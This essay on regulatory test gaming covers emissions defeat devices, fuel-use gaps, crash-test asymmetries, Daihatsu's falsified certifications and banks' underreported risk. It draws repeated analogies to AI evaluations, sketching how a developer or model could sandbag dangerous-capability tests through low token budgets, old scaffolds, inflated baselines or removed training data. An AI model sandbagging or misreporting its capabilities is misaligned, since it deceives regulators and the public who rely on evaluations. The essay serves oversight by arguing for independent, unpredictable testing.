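For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and in the hills of California. They reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit, depending on the route, and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The report did not name the manufacturers, but the first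 two cars were Volkswagens.

Then California's regulator put the two worst cars through the official laboratory test, and both passed easily. One emitted 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory but averaged 0.26 grams, about 16 times as much, on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

Thompson and colleagues had also considered some innocent explanations. They had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. Cold engines pollute more, but the road tests began with warm ones. The car on the long drive sometimes met the limit on flat roads at a steady speed, so its equipment could clean the exhaust. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

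Establishing the cause took another 16 months. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA's first notice of violation, on 18 September, covered about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. A second notice in November covered larger diesels that emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a final American total of about 590,000 vehicles, and Scientific American reported that Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide.

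In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. By July 2026 the scandal had cost it more than €32 billion, including compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Contag and colleagues later studied the engine software and its documentation to work out how the device operated. They got some of this material from car-tuning enthusiasts and could not be certain that all of it was authentic, but key parts of the documents matched the code.

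The device worked because a car following a published test covers a known distance by each moment. For each test it could recognise, the software stored upper and lower limits on the distance covered so far. If a test car should have travelled between 4 and 6 kilometres after ten minutes, for example, a car that had gone 18 kilometres on the motorway or 1 kilometre in a traffic jam could not be in that test. Once a car had gone outside the limits for every test, the software switched to its normal driving mode and stayed there.

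The setting that controlled all this was named the "customer-specific acoustic condition" in the software, although it affected much more than noise. Versions from 2005 and 2006 had no distance profiles and used simpler checks. There were five profiles by May 2007 and seven by January 2009. Over roughly the same period, the number of engine subsystems that referred to the setting grew from two to ten.

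In December 2014, when California was already investigating Volkswagen, new software for some Passats also began checking the angle of the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. These versions also recognised far more test cycles than the others, so investigators using standard tests would have had even less chance of catching these cars.

Contag and colleagues built a program to search for this kind of device and found potential ones in 406 of 926 software versions. The program wouldn't have found the device in the Fiat 500X, whose software had no distance profiles. That software reduced how often the car cleaned out its NOx trap after the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of an official test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and a timer would be consistent with the literal wording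 of that denial because it only measures how long the engine has run.

A regulator that repeated the official test on any of these cars would have got the same low result as the manufacturer. Likewise, an outside evaluator who reran an AI developer's own test with the same prompts and scaffold would get the same low score as the developer. The second test has to differ from the first to reveal the problem.

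### Where optimisation ends and cheating begins

A car can pollute more on the road than in the test without having an illegal device. Most cars adjust their emission controls as they drive, for example to get more power on a steep hill. American law bans devices that weaken the controls in normal use, but it exempts devices needed to start the engine or to prevent damage or an accident, as well as devices that operate in conditions the test substantially covers.

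European law has nearly the same exemptions. According to ICCT (2016), the important difference was in how manufacturers obtained them and in the penalties. In the United States, a manufacturer applying for approval has to give the EPA a list of all such devices, including what each one senses and why the car needs it. A manufacturer that leaves one out has broken the rules, even if the device is justified.

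After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. An article from the University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, by more than six times on average. Most of these manufacturers did not hide how their cars operated and claimed that their devices were exempt.

Many cars reduced their exhaust cleaning when the weather was too cold or too hot, supposedly to protect the engine. The European Union's highest court ruled in July 2022 that this was illegal in most cases, and in March 2023 that owners were entitled to compensation, as Euronews (2023) reported. In August 2025 the same court held that official approval of a car does not exempt its manufacturer from liability. National courts may limit compensation to 15% of the purchase price if that adequately covers the loss,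 according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025).

Britain's High Court took a much narrower view in July 2026, in a case brought by about 1.6 million people. *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) defines a defeat device as one that senses some feature of the test and is meant to make the emission controls work better when it detects that feature. The owners had to show more than that the controls worked less well on the road. Both sides had agreed that the cars, built between 2012 and 2017, did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test.

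The judge rejected most of the allegations. According to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm that represents owners, she found illegal devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles. She said a broader definition would have covered devices in cars from every lead manufacturer in the trial, although many of the claims would still have failed. She refused permission to appeal on 8 October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The owners' lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal directly, so the definition may change again.

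Under the British ruling, a manufacturer may build a car that is clean in test conditions and dirty in most others, provided the car isn't designed to recognise the test. Most of AI developers' discretion is similar. They can test a model with a small token budget or an old scaffold without falsifying anything, and a rule against deliberate sandbagging would not cover either choice.

### How official fuel use drifted away from the road

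Most of the error in official fuel-use figures did not come from defeat devices. Burning a litre of fuel always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide (CO2), so fuel use and CO2 emissions rise and fall together. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) combined records for about a million cars from 13 sources in seven European countries. On average, new cars in 2001 emitted about 9% more CO2 on the road than in the official test, and new cars in 2015 emitted 42% more.

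Most of the apparent progress therefore didn't happen on the road. The official average for new European cars fell from about 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre to about 120 over that period, or 29%. If road emissions were 9% above the first figure and 42% above the second, they fell from about 185 grams to 170, or only 8%.

Drivers have always driven less gently than the test assumes, which could explain a constant gap, but driving habits can't have changed enough in 14 years to explain such a large increase. Europe's old test let manufacturers choose a light version of the car, pump up its tyres, start with a fully charged battery and run the test near the warm end of the permitted temperature range. They could also declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. Each choice might cut the result by only a few per cent, but five cuts of 4% would together lower it by about 18%,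 enough to create a 23% gap in a car that otherwise had none.

The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee used Dutch drivers' fuel purchases to study this gaming in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021). They found that it increased sharply as European limits on CO2 tightened. Buyers who believed the official figures paid for fuel savings they never got. But gaming a test costs carmakers less than redesigning an engine, and competition passed part of the saving on to buyers in lower prices. In most of their simulations, buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost from the false information.

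If that is right, customers can't be relied on to complain, because the main harm falls on people who never bought the car. AI customers are in a similar position. A company that pays for a model wants it early and with few restrictions, and if the model helped a criminal, someone else would probably suffer.

The gap was smaller in the United States. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quotes ICCT researcher Uwe Tietge, who credited independent American testing of cars already on the road. American fuel-economy labels also use adjusted figures closer to ordinary driving, so the two regions' gaps aren't fully comparable.

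### When a worse result pays

In 2017, Europe began to replace its old laboratory test with a longer and stricter one. It planned to set the CO2 targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from each manufacturer's 2021 level under the new test. For a few years, this gave manufacturers a reason to declare high emissions instead of low ones, because a higher starting point would make their later targets easier to meet. Declaring a high figure carried little risk in the meantime, since regulators still used the old test to decide whether a manufacturer met its current target.

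In 2018 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that manufacturers were declaring CO2 values about 4.5% higher on average than those measured in the tests, and up to 13% higher for some cars. Some also appeared to have run the tests with a flat battery, or with the system that stops the engine at red lights switched off. Suppose a car really emits 100 grams per kilometre and its maker has to achieve a 15% cut. Declaring 104.5 grams instead of 100 raises the target from 85 grams to 88.8, which removes about a quarter of the required cut.

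The Commission could not prove why carmakers had declared high figures, and a cautious company might do so to ensure that later checks never exceeded the declared value. But the same industry had spent years producing low figures when low figures benefited it. European lawmakers responded by basing the targets on measured values instead of declared ones.

AI thresholds measured against a baseline are open to the same tactic. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI is advancing at twice the expected rate. The higher the company sets the expected rate, the less likely its models are to cross the threshold.

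### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a petrol or diesel engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Its official CO2 figure depends on how much of the driving the regulator assumes will be electric. For example, a car might emit 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the regulator assumes that 75% of driving is electric, the official figure is 37.5 grams. If only 25% of the owner's driving is electric, the real figure is 112.5 grams, three times as high.

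Real use was even worse than that. Since 2021, all new cars in the EU have had to carry a fuel-use meter. The European Commission published the first results in 2024, mostly for cars registered in 2021. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much CO2 as their official figures, and ordinary petrol and diesel cars about 20% more.

The formula was based on assumptions about how people would use a new kind of car, but many drivers rarely plugged theirs in, especially company-car drivers whose employers paid for the petrol. Manufacturers did not need to cheat to get the low figures, which helped them meet their targets. The Commission has since changed the formula to assume less electric driving, starting with new models in 2025.

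Without the meters, regulators would have had to keep arguing about samples and surveys. The 20% figure for ordinary cars also suggests that the new laboratory test is more realistic than the old one, although the ICCT's 42% figure came from different kinds of records. But the improvement may not last. The ICCT later studied German drivers' fuel records and found that the gap under the new test grew from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to 14% for those registered in 2022. The rules did not use the meter readings to decide whether a manufacturer met its targets, so manufacturers still had a reason to optimise for the laboratory test.

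### Testing on the road

American regulators had already dealt with a similar problem in lorries. In the 1990s, seven manufacturers sold about 1.3 million diesel lorry engines whose software switched to a fuel-saving mode during steady motorway driving. This raised NOx emissions to as much as three times the limit. The engines passed the official test because it included little driving of that kind.

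The companies settled with the US government in 1998. They paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, agreed to spend several times as much on cleaner engines and other projects, and had to meet the next set of emission standards 15 months early. More importantly for later cases, they accepted limits on emissions across a wide range of ordinary driving, not only in the laboratory cycle. A research centre at West Virginia University developed portable measuring equipment for the road tests that the settlements required, and later exposed Volkswagen.

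Regulators made road testing a permanent requirement for truck engines. EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* contains the results that manufacturers submit, with confidential business information removed. Manufacturers run these tests themselves, which leaves them some control over the results. A later section discusses whether it is better to have someone else do the testing.

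A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices. It began to vary driving patterns and conditions in its tests in ways that manufacturers could not predict. The screening soon led to a case against Fiat Chrysler over about 104,000 diesel vehicles, which the company settled in 2019 with a civil penalty of $305 million. Daimler, which makes Mercedes cars, agreed in 2020 to pay $875 million over about 250,000 diesels.

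Europe added a compulsory road test for new models in September 2017. A car carries portable instruments on public roads for between an hour and a half and two hours, in traffic that nobody can script. Manufacturers argued that they needed time to adapt and that portable instruments were less accurate than laboratory ones, so regulators let cars exceed the laboratory limit by a set factor. For a diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, the rules worked out as follows:

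| New models from | Permitted multiple of the limit | NOx allowed on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued because they thought the first multiple, 2.1, weakened the legal limit. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022 because the higher court held that they had no right to bring the case. The lenient first multiple may still have been worthwhile, because it applied on real roads and was a large improvement on diesels that had averaged more than six times the limit.

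Remote sensing provides evidence that the cars actually became cleaner. Roadside instruments shine a beam of light through the exhaust of passing cars. A single reading lasts less than a second, which is too short to show much about one car, but thousands give a reliable average for a model. Roadside campaigns in several European cities have found much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones that had met the same laboratory limit. Manufacturers don't choose which cars are measured or know in advance when it will happen.

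The road test counts only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer can still optimise for those ranges. However, they are much wider than those of a single 20-minute laboratory cycle, and making a car that is clean throughout them and dirty everywhere else would cost more.

In-use testing would be harder for AI than for cars. Every car on the road produces exhaust, and anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A model might have the ability to help make a biological weapon for years without anyone asking it to, and if somebody did ask, the developer might be the only one to see the conversation. Ordinary use reveals more about common abilities such as programming. For rare and dangerous abilities, the nearest equivalent to a road test is testing by an outside team that sets its own tasks and doesn't disclose them to the developer in advance.

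### Penalties and repeat offenders

American penalties for emissions cheating have risen enormously:

| Case | Vehicles or engines | Penalties | Penalty per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1995 | 470,000 | $11 million | $23 |
| Seven truck-engine makers, 1998 | 1.3 million | $83.4 million | $64 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | 590,000 | $4.3 billion | $7,300 |
| Cummins, 2024 | 960,000 | $1.675 billion | $1,700 |

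The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and they leave out recalls, repairs and compensation. Volkswagen's total also settles some customs and financial claims.

Cummins appears in the table twice because it was also one of the seven companies that settled in 1998. In December 2023 it agreed to pay the largest civil penalty in the history of the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. The government alleged that about 630,000 of its engines for Ram pickup trucks, from model years 2013 to 2019, had defeat devices, and that about 330,000 more, from 2019 to 2023, had undisclosed emission-control software. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing and said it had found no evidence of bad faith.

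The 1998 settlement did not prevent a second case against Cummins. It is harder to say whether Volkswagen's punishment deterred anyone, because Cummins had designed and sold many of the engines in that case before 2017. The later engines are some evidence that it did not, but the allegation about them was less serious.

Penalties also depend on who can sue. Law360's *FCA, Cummins Win Ram Diesel Suit Over EPA Preemption* reports that a federal judge in Michigan ended a class action by Ram owners who accused FCA and Cummins of falsely marketing the trucks as cleaner and more efficient than other diesels. The judge held that the Clean Air Act overrides such claims. Where courts take this view, manufacturers face less risk of losing customer lawsuits, so they have more reason to think only about the regulator.

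Even Volkswagen's €32 billion bill might not have deterred a company that expected to get away with cheating. The bill comes to about €2,900 for each of the 11 million cars. If cheating saved €300 a car, it would have been profitable on average for any company that put its chance of being caught below about 10%. Volkswagen's American cars had passed the official test for years, so the company could reasonably have thought its risk was lower than that. Regular road tests would have made cheating less profitable without a larger fine, because they would have raised the chance of being caught. If that chance had been 50%, a penalty of €600 a car would have been enough to cancel out the saving.

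## What did crash tests improve, and what did they miss?

Crash tests show how a manufacturer can satisfy a test without fully serving its purpose, and why employees falsify results even for products they believe are safe. They can't show how often companies deliberately score low, because carmakers want high scores, whereas an AI developer near a capability threshold may want a low one.

### Strengthening one side of the car

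The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its ratings have no legal force, but carmakers compete for them. In its first crash test, introduced in 1995, a car hits a barrier that covers 40% of its front. Almost all models eventually earned good ratings. But IIHS found that in about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or badly injured drivers of good-rated cars, the car had hit something, such as a tree or another car, with only a front corner.

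In 2012 IIHS added a "small overlap" test, in which the driver's-side 25% of a vehicle's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. The impact bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs crash energy. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating at first, and 40% were rated poor. By mid-2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

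IIHS had tested only the driver's side because every car has a driver but many have no front passenger. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. They measured intrusion, which is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives these results:

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
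|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Little difference |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door opened during the crash, which could have let a passenger fall out, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. Only these two models looked different on the driver's and passenger's sides when the engineers removed the bumper covers. The engineers thought that Subaru and Mazda had probably used a stronger material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side alone, which nobody could have found by looking at the car.

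The carmakers may have acted in good faith. IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Cars are also slightly asymmetrical because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side.

However, a further check suggests that incentives mattered. The engineers ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Carmakers sell many of the same models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the 40% test on that side, so both sides have to be strong. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and carmakers faced it only on the driver's side. In that test, the RAV4 had 13 inches more intrusion on the passenger's side than on the driver's side.

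An AI developer could do something similar in reverse. Suppose a biology test relies heavily on questions about one family of viruses. A developer could leave papers on that family out of the training data, which would lower the model's score but leave it just as useful to someone working with another family. The score would be accurate for the questions asked, and the model would be slightly safer, but much less so than the score implied.

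IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in October 2017, 16 months after it published the results for the seven SUVs, and required a good or acceptable result for its top award for 2018. IIHS's *On the right side* (2017) reports that ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, and none had a marginal or poor structure. Intrusion was still greater on the passenger's side in some cars, reaching 9 inches in the Mazda 6, compared with 5 on the driver's side, and 7 inches in the Volkswagen Passat, compared with 4.

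Midsize cars and small SUVs aren't directly comparable, so these results alone don't prove that the new test caused the improvement. But small SUVs also did better later. In one round described in Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*, five of seven earned good ratings. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned good ratings on both sides.

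### The back seat

The same thing happened to rear passengers. In 2022 IIHS updated its original 40% test by adding a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child, behind the driver. It kept the same speed, barrier and overlap, so the new results are reasonably comparable with the old ones. All 15 small SUVs in the first group tested had good ratings in the original test. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that only two earned a good rating in the updated test, and nine were rated poor.

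Carmakers had made front seats safer with better airbags and seat belts that tighten as a crash begins, but had rarely fitted this equipment in the back. In vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, the risk of fatal injury was 46% higher for people wearing seat belts in the back than for those in the front, even though carmakers had not made the back seat more dangerous.

Once the back seat counted towards the ratings, many carmakers improved it. IIHS (2026) required a good result in the updated test for any of its 2026 awards, and 63 vehicles had qualified by March, including the Honda HR-V and the Hyundai Tucson, which had both received poor ratings in 2022. No minivan qualified, although minivans are meant for families.

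### Did better ratings save lives?

A car designed to do well in a test might not protect people any better on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) examined this by comparing driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of vehicles rated good in the small overlap test were 12% less likely to die than drivers of those rated poor. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, although the 5% could have been due to chance.

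The benefit is probably much larger in the crashes that the test imitates. Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort included every kind of frontal crash. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the better designs helped only in those, a 12% reduction overall would mean that deaths in small overlap crashes fell by almost half. But the tiny difference between good and acceptable vehicles suggests that the last changes a carmaker needed for a good rating may have added little protection.

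In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimated that five IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They compared actual deaths with the number they would have expected if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen. Suppose that share rises from 10% to 80%, good-rated vehicles have a death rate 20% below the rest, and 1,000 people then die in a year. About 1,167 people would have died with the original 10% share, so the estimate for that year would be about 167 lives saved.

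This estimate is less reliable than the 12% figure. The researchers work for IIHS and were evaluating its programme. They did not adjust for drivers' ages or vehicles' weights, and some of the improvements might have happened without the ratings. They tried to limit this last problem by comparing only vehicles with the same main safety features, such as airbags.

The driver-side small overlap test accounted for an estimated 3,600 or so of the lives saved, compared with only 185 for the passenger-side test, which started five years later. A good passenger-side rating was associated with just 3% fewer deaths among people wearing seat belts. One likely reason is that the count included everyone killed in the front seats, and a stronger passenger side does little to protect drivers. Even so, the evidence that the passenger-side test saved lives is much weaker than the evidence that it changed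 how carmakers built their cars.

Overall, crash ratings have done far more good than Europe's old fuel-use test, under which most of the reported improvement did not occur in real driving. Carmakers could improve a fuel figure by pumping up the tyres for the day, but to do well in an IIHS crash test they generally had to build a stronger car or fit better airbags and belts, which also protect people in real crashes. An AI developer can lower a score by testing less, which does not make anyone safer.

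### How Daihatsu falsified its tests

A carmaker can also avoid the work of building a safer car by falsifying the results. In Japan the government approves each mass-produced model before sale. Officials watch some of the tests, and the manufacturer runs others itself and submits the results. (American carmakers certify the safety of their own cars, a system that a later section discusses.)

In April 2023 Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, admitted to cheating in side-collision tests of four models for overseas markets. Its staff had cut notches into the back of the test cars' plastic door lining so that it would break without leaving sharp edges, but the cars it sold had no notches. In May it admitted to testing one side of two hybrid models against a pole and submitting the result as if it came from the other side. Its staff had neither the time nor a spare car to run the missing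 test.

Between these two admissions, Daihatsu appointed an independent committee of two lawyers and a former transport ministry official. The committee's *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), a summary of its investigation, lists another 174 irregularities, the oldest from 1989 and a growing number from 2014 onwards. Staff put false information in the test documents in 143 cases, tampered with cars or equipment in 28, and manipulated the original data in three. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) lists 64 affected models, including 22 that Toyota sold.

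In some side-collision tests, Daihatsu's staff used a timer to inflate the airbags because the company had not finished developing the airbag control unit when the tests were due. In a real crash, a sensor has to detect the impact and the control unit has to inflate the airbag at the right moment. The tests could show that an inflated airbag protected the dummy, but not that the airbag would inflate in time.

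Other false entries concealed tests that were harder than the rules required. In one test of how badly a car injures pedestrians, the impact was faster than the permitted range. The car still passed, but the tester recorded a lower speed to avoid explaining the discrepancy to the examiners.

That car was probably safe, and many of the staff believed, mostly correctly, that the other cars they had tested were too. Daihatsu's checks found only one possible breach of the safety standards, which concerned whether doors would unlock after a side collision, and an outside testing company endorsed its other findings. In January 2024 the transport ministry withdrew its approval of three models still in production because of especially serious cheating, and government testers later found that these models broke the standard on fuel leaks in rear collisions. Daihatsu's reassurance had therefore been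 wrong, because the suspect doors were on other models, which it had stopped making in 2023.

The committee blamed extreme pressure to meet deadlines. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and its schedules left no time for problems. Certification came last, so every earlier delay left less time for it. Crash tests destroy cars, and the company provided few test cars in order to save money. Staff therefore often had only one chance to pass, and their colleagues took it for granted that they would.

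Managers knew little about certification, and staff saw no point in asking them for help. From 2013 the same department ran many of the crash tests, wrote the reports and prepared the documents for the government, so nobody independent compared the three. The committee found no sign that senior managers had ordered or knowingly tolerated the cheating, but it held the executives mainly responsible because they had shortened development without considering that this might lead people to cheat.

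AI companies could easily create the same conditions. They often test for dangerous abilities shortly before a release, when a bad result is most disruptive, and few people outside the testing team may understand the work. The team could feel that it had to produce a low score even if nobody ordered one.

Daihatsu's employees used its internal reporting system 1,968 times between 2011 and mid-2023, but apart from a few suggestions about underlying problems, none of these reports pointed to the cheating. It was discovered only after someone contacted an outside organisation. The committee concluded that employees didn't trust the company to correct itself. In 2022, Daihatsu passed about 60% of the cases it investigated back to the department where the problem had arisen.

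### What the ministry found at other carmakers

After the Daihatsu scandal and another at Toyota Industries, which had falsified emissions tests of industrial engines, the transport ministry ordered 85 companies to check their own applications for irregularities. *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), a report by the ministry's study group on certification fraud, describes what five of them admitted in May 2024. Honda's irregularities, which included falsified documents for noise tests, affected 22 models. Mazda's violations, which included rewriting engine software for a power test, covered five models. Yamaha reported irregularities in three models and Suzuki in one.

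Toyota reported seven models, and its violations included setting off airbags with a timer, as Daihatsu had done. In *Toyota Announces Results of Investigation into Model Certification Applications* (Toyota Times, 2024), the company said that all the cars met legal standards and were safe to drive. On 5 July Toyota told the ministry that it had found no further cases. Government inspectors then visited and found seven more affected models, so Toyota's own investigation had missed half of the models now known to be affected. In one test, staff had used a different steering wheel from the one specified and replaced the photographs to hide it.

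The Daihatsu committee found that staff often excused missing tests by arguing that a car had already passed a harder one during development. This can be a good argument, since a car that protects a pedestrian at a higher speed will usually do so at a lower one. But the carmaker decides which test counts as harder, and officials can't check its reasoning if the documents describe a test that never took place. An AI developer might also have good reasons to replace a specified test with one it considers better, but it should report the test it ran.

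### The reforms

Daihatsu moved its certification staff out of the development division in June 2023 and separated the people who design cars from those who evaluate them. The committee welcomed this but worried that the two groups would keep working together to get cars through the tests.

The ministry's study group had reason to doubt that tougher penalties would be enough, because earlier measures had not prevented the later cases. Japan had tightened its audits or penalties after scandals at Mitsubishi in 2016, Nissan in 2017 and Hino in 2022. It had also started unannounced visits, because some factories had removed unqualified inspectors from the production line on the day officials came.

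In December 2024 the group recommended that every carmaker name a director responsible for certification and report to the government on its internal controls. It also proposed that officials take finished cars from the production line and test them, more often at companies with weak controls. Because officials would choose the cars, it would be much harder to pass with a specially prepared one, such as a car with notches in its door lining.

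## How have banks lowered their measured risk?

A bank saves money when its measured risk is low, while a carmaker wants high crash-test scores, so the bank's incentives are closer to those of an AI developer near a capability threshold. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Regulators require more capital for riskier loans. Banks generally find capital more expensive than deposits, so they want to hold less of it.

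Regulators judge a bank's strength by its capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates those assets by multiplying each loan by a risk weight. A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of loans at an average weight of 100% has a ratio of 8%. If new estimates reduce the average weight to 80%, its risk-weighted assets fall to $80 billion and its ratio rises to 10%, although the loans, borrowers and capital have not changed. If the minimum ratio is 8%, the bank can now lend another $25 billion.

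Large banks calculate many of these weights with internal models, which use the bank's own estimates of how likely its borrowers are to default. Supervisors must approve the models, but the bank builds them and supplies the data. Supervisors also organise stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession.

### Loans that defaulted more often than predicted

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied German banks as they began to use internal models to set their capital requirements. Supervisors certified the models one portfolio at a time, once they trusted each one. A bank could therefore have some loans under the new approach and others under the old one, in which its own estimates didn't affect its capital requirement. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute under the same title, default estimates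 and risk weights were significantly lower for the portfolios that had already moved to the new approach.

Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than banks' models predicted, according to *The limits of model-based regulation*. For example, if a model predicted that 20 of 1,000 borrowers would default, 25 to 30 would actually default. Loans that banks made under the new approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, but much lower risk weights.

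*Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study of German loans, found that default estimates were too low only where a low estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold. Estimates for loans under the traditional approach did not have this error. This suggests that the low estimates were not due to the global financial crisis alone, though it struck soon after the reform and might have led even an unbiased model to predict too few defaults.

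Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they made under the new approach. This suggests that the staff who set the rates recognised the extra risk, even though the models used for regulation did not reflect it. It doesn't prove that anyone lied, because other people may have built the models.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Two banks can disagree in good faith about a borrower. One may have handled a company's payments for 20 years and know that it is safer than its accounts suggest. If such knowledge explained the differences between banks' models, forcing the models to agree would throw away useful information.

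Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this explanation with syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. Each bank reports its own estimate of the risk to regulators, so differences between borrowers can't explain gaps between the estimates. The paper found that banks' estimates of the probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point across whole portfolios. The later published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reports that banks with less capital gave lower estimates.

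A bank's private knowledge about its borrowers wouldn't normally depend on how much capital the bank has. Plosser and Santos adjusted for each bank's permanent tendency to give high or low estimates, in case some banks were optimists that both held little capital and underestimated risk. Low capital was still linked to low risk estimates. The link was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, for which a low estimate saves more capital or is harder for a supervisor to challenge.

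They also found that the estimates of banks with little capital explained the loans' interest rates less well, and concluded that these estimates contained less information. This is weaker evidence, because the lenders in a syndicate agree on a price together, and that price might not reflect something only one of them knew. But the pattern as a whole is hard to explain by honest disagreement alone.

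If AI developers behave like these banks, the least reliable claims that a model is below a threshold will come from companies that don't yet have the safeguards required above it. Anthropic's weak survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is less worrying in this respect because the company already had the required security.

### Trading losses that exceeded the forecast

Banks' estimates of trading risk are easier to check, because the bank finds out every day how much it has gained or lost. The usual measure is value-at-risk, a loss the bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. At the 1% level, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

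*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their capital fell. The first draft (2014) reported three times as many exceptions when capital fell by one standard deviation. Underreporting was especially frequent at banks with large trading operations and when the financial system was under strain, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

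Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern by reducing a bank's capital and causing unexpected losses at the same time. To test whether banks were instead underreporting risk to save capital, Begley and colleagues used a point in the international rules at which the benefit of underreporting suddenly changes. Banks' behaviour there supported the underreporting explanation.

The rules did penalize inaccurate models. As Begley and colleagues explain, a bank's capital charge was its reported value-at-risk times a multiplier that depended on its exceptions over the past year. The multiplier was 3 for up to four exceptions and rose to 4 for ten or more. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is $15 million but it reports $10 million. If its gains and losses follow a normal distribution, it will have about 15 exceptions a year, and its multiplier will rise to 4. Its charge will then be $40 million,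 compared with $45 million if it had reported honestly.

In this example, the bank is almost certain to be caught but still saves money. The supervisor could also reject the model, a more serious threat than the higher multiplier. AI developers face no equivalent of the daily count of exceptions, because a mistaken rule-out may never cause visible harm.

### JPMorgan's new model

Banks can also lower their measured risk by replacing the model that measures it. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes one case. In January 2012, a JPMorgan office that traded credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts) took on so much risk that the whole bank exceeded its value-at-risk limit. At the end of the month, the office adopted a new model that cut its reported value-at-risk from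 $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to their positions. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

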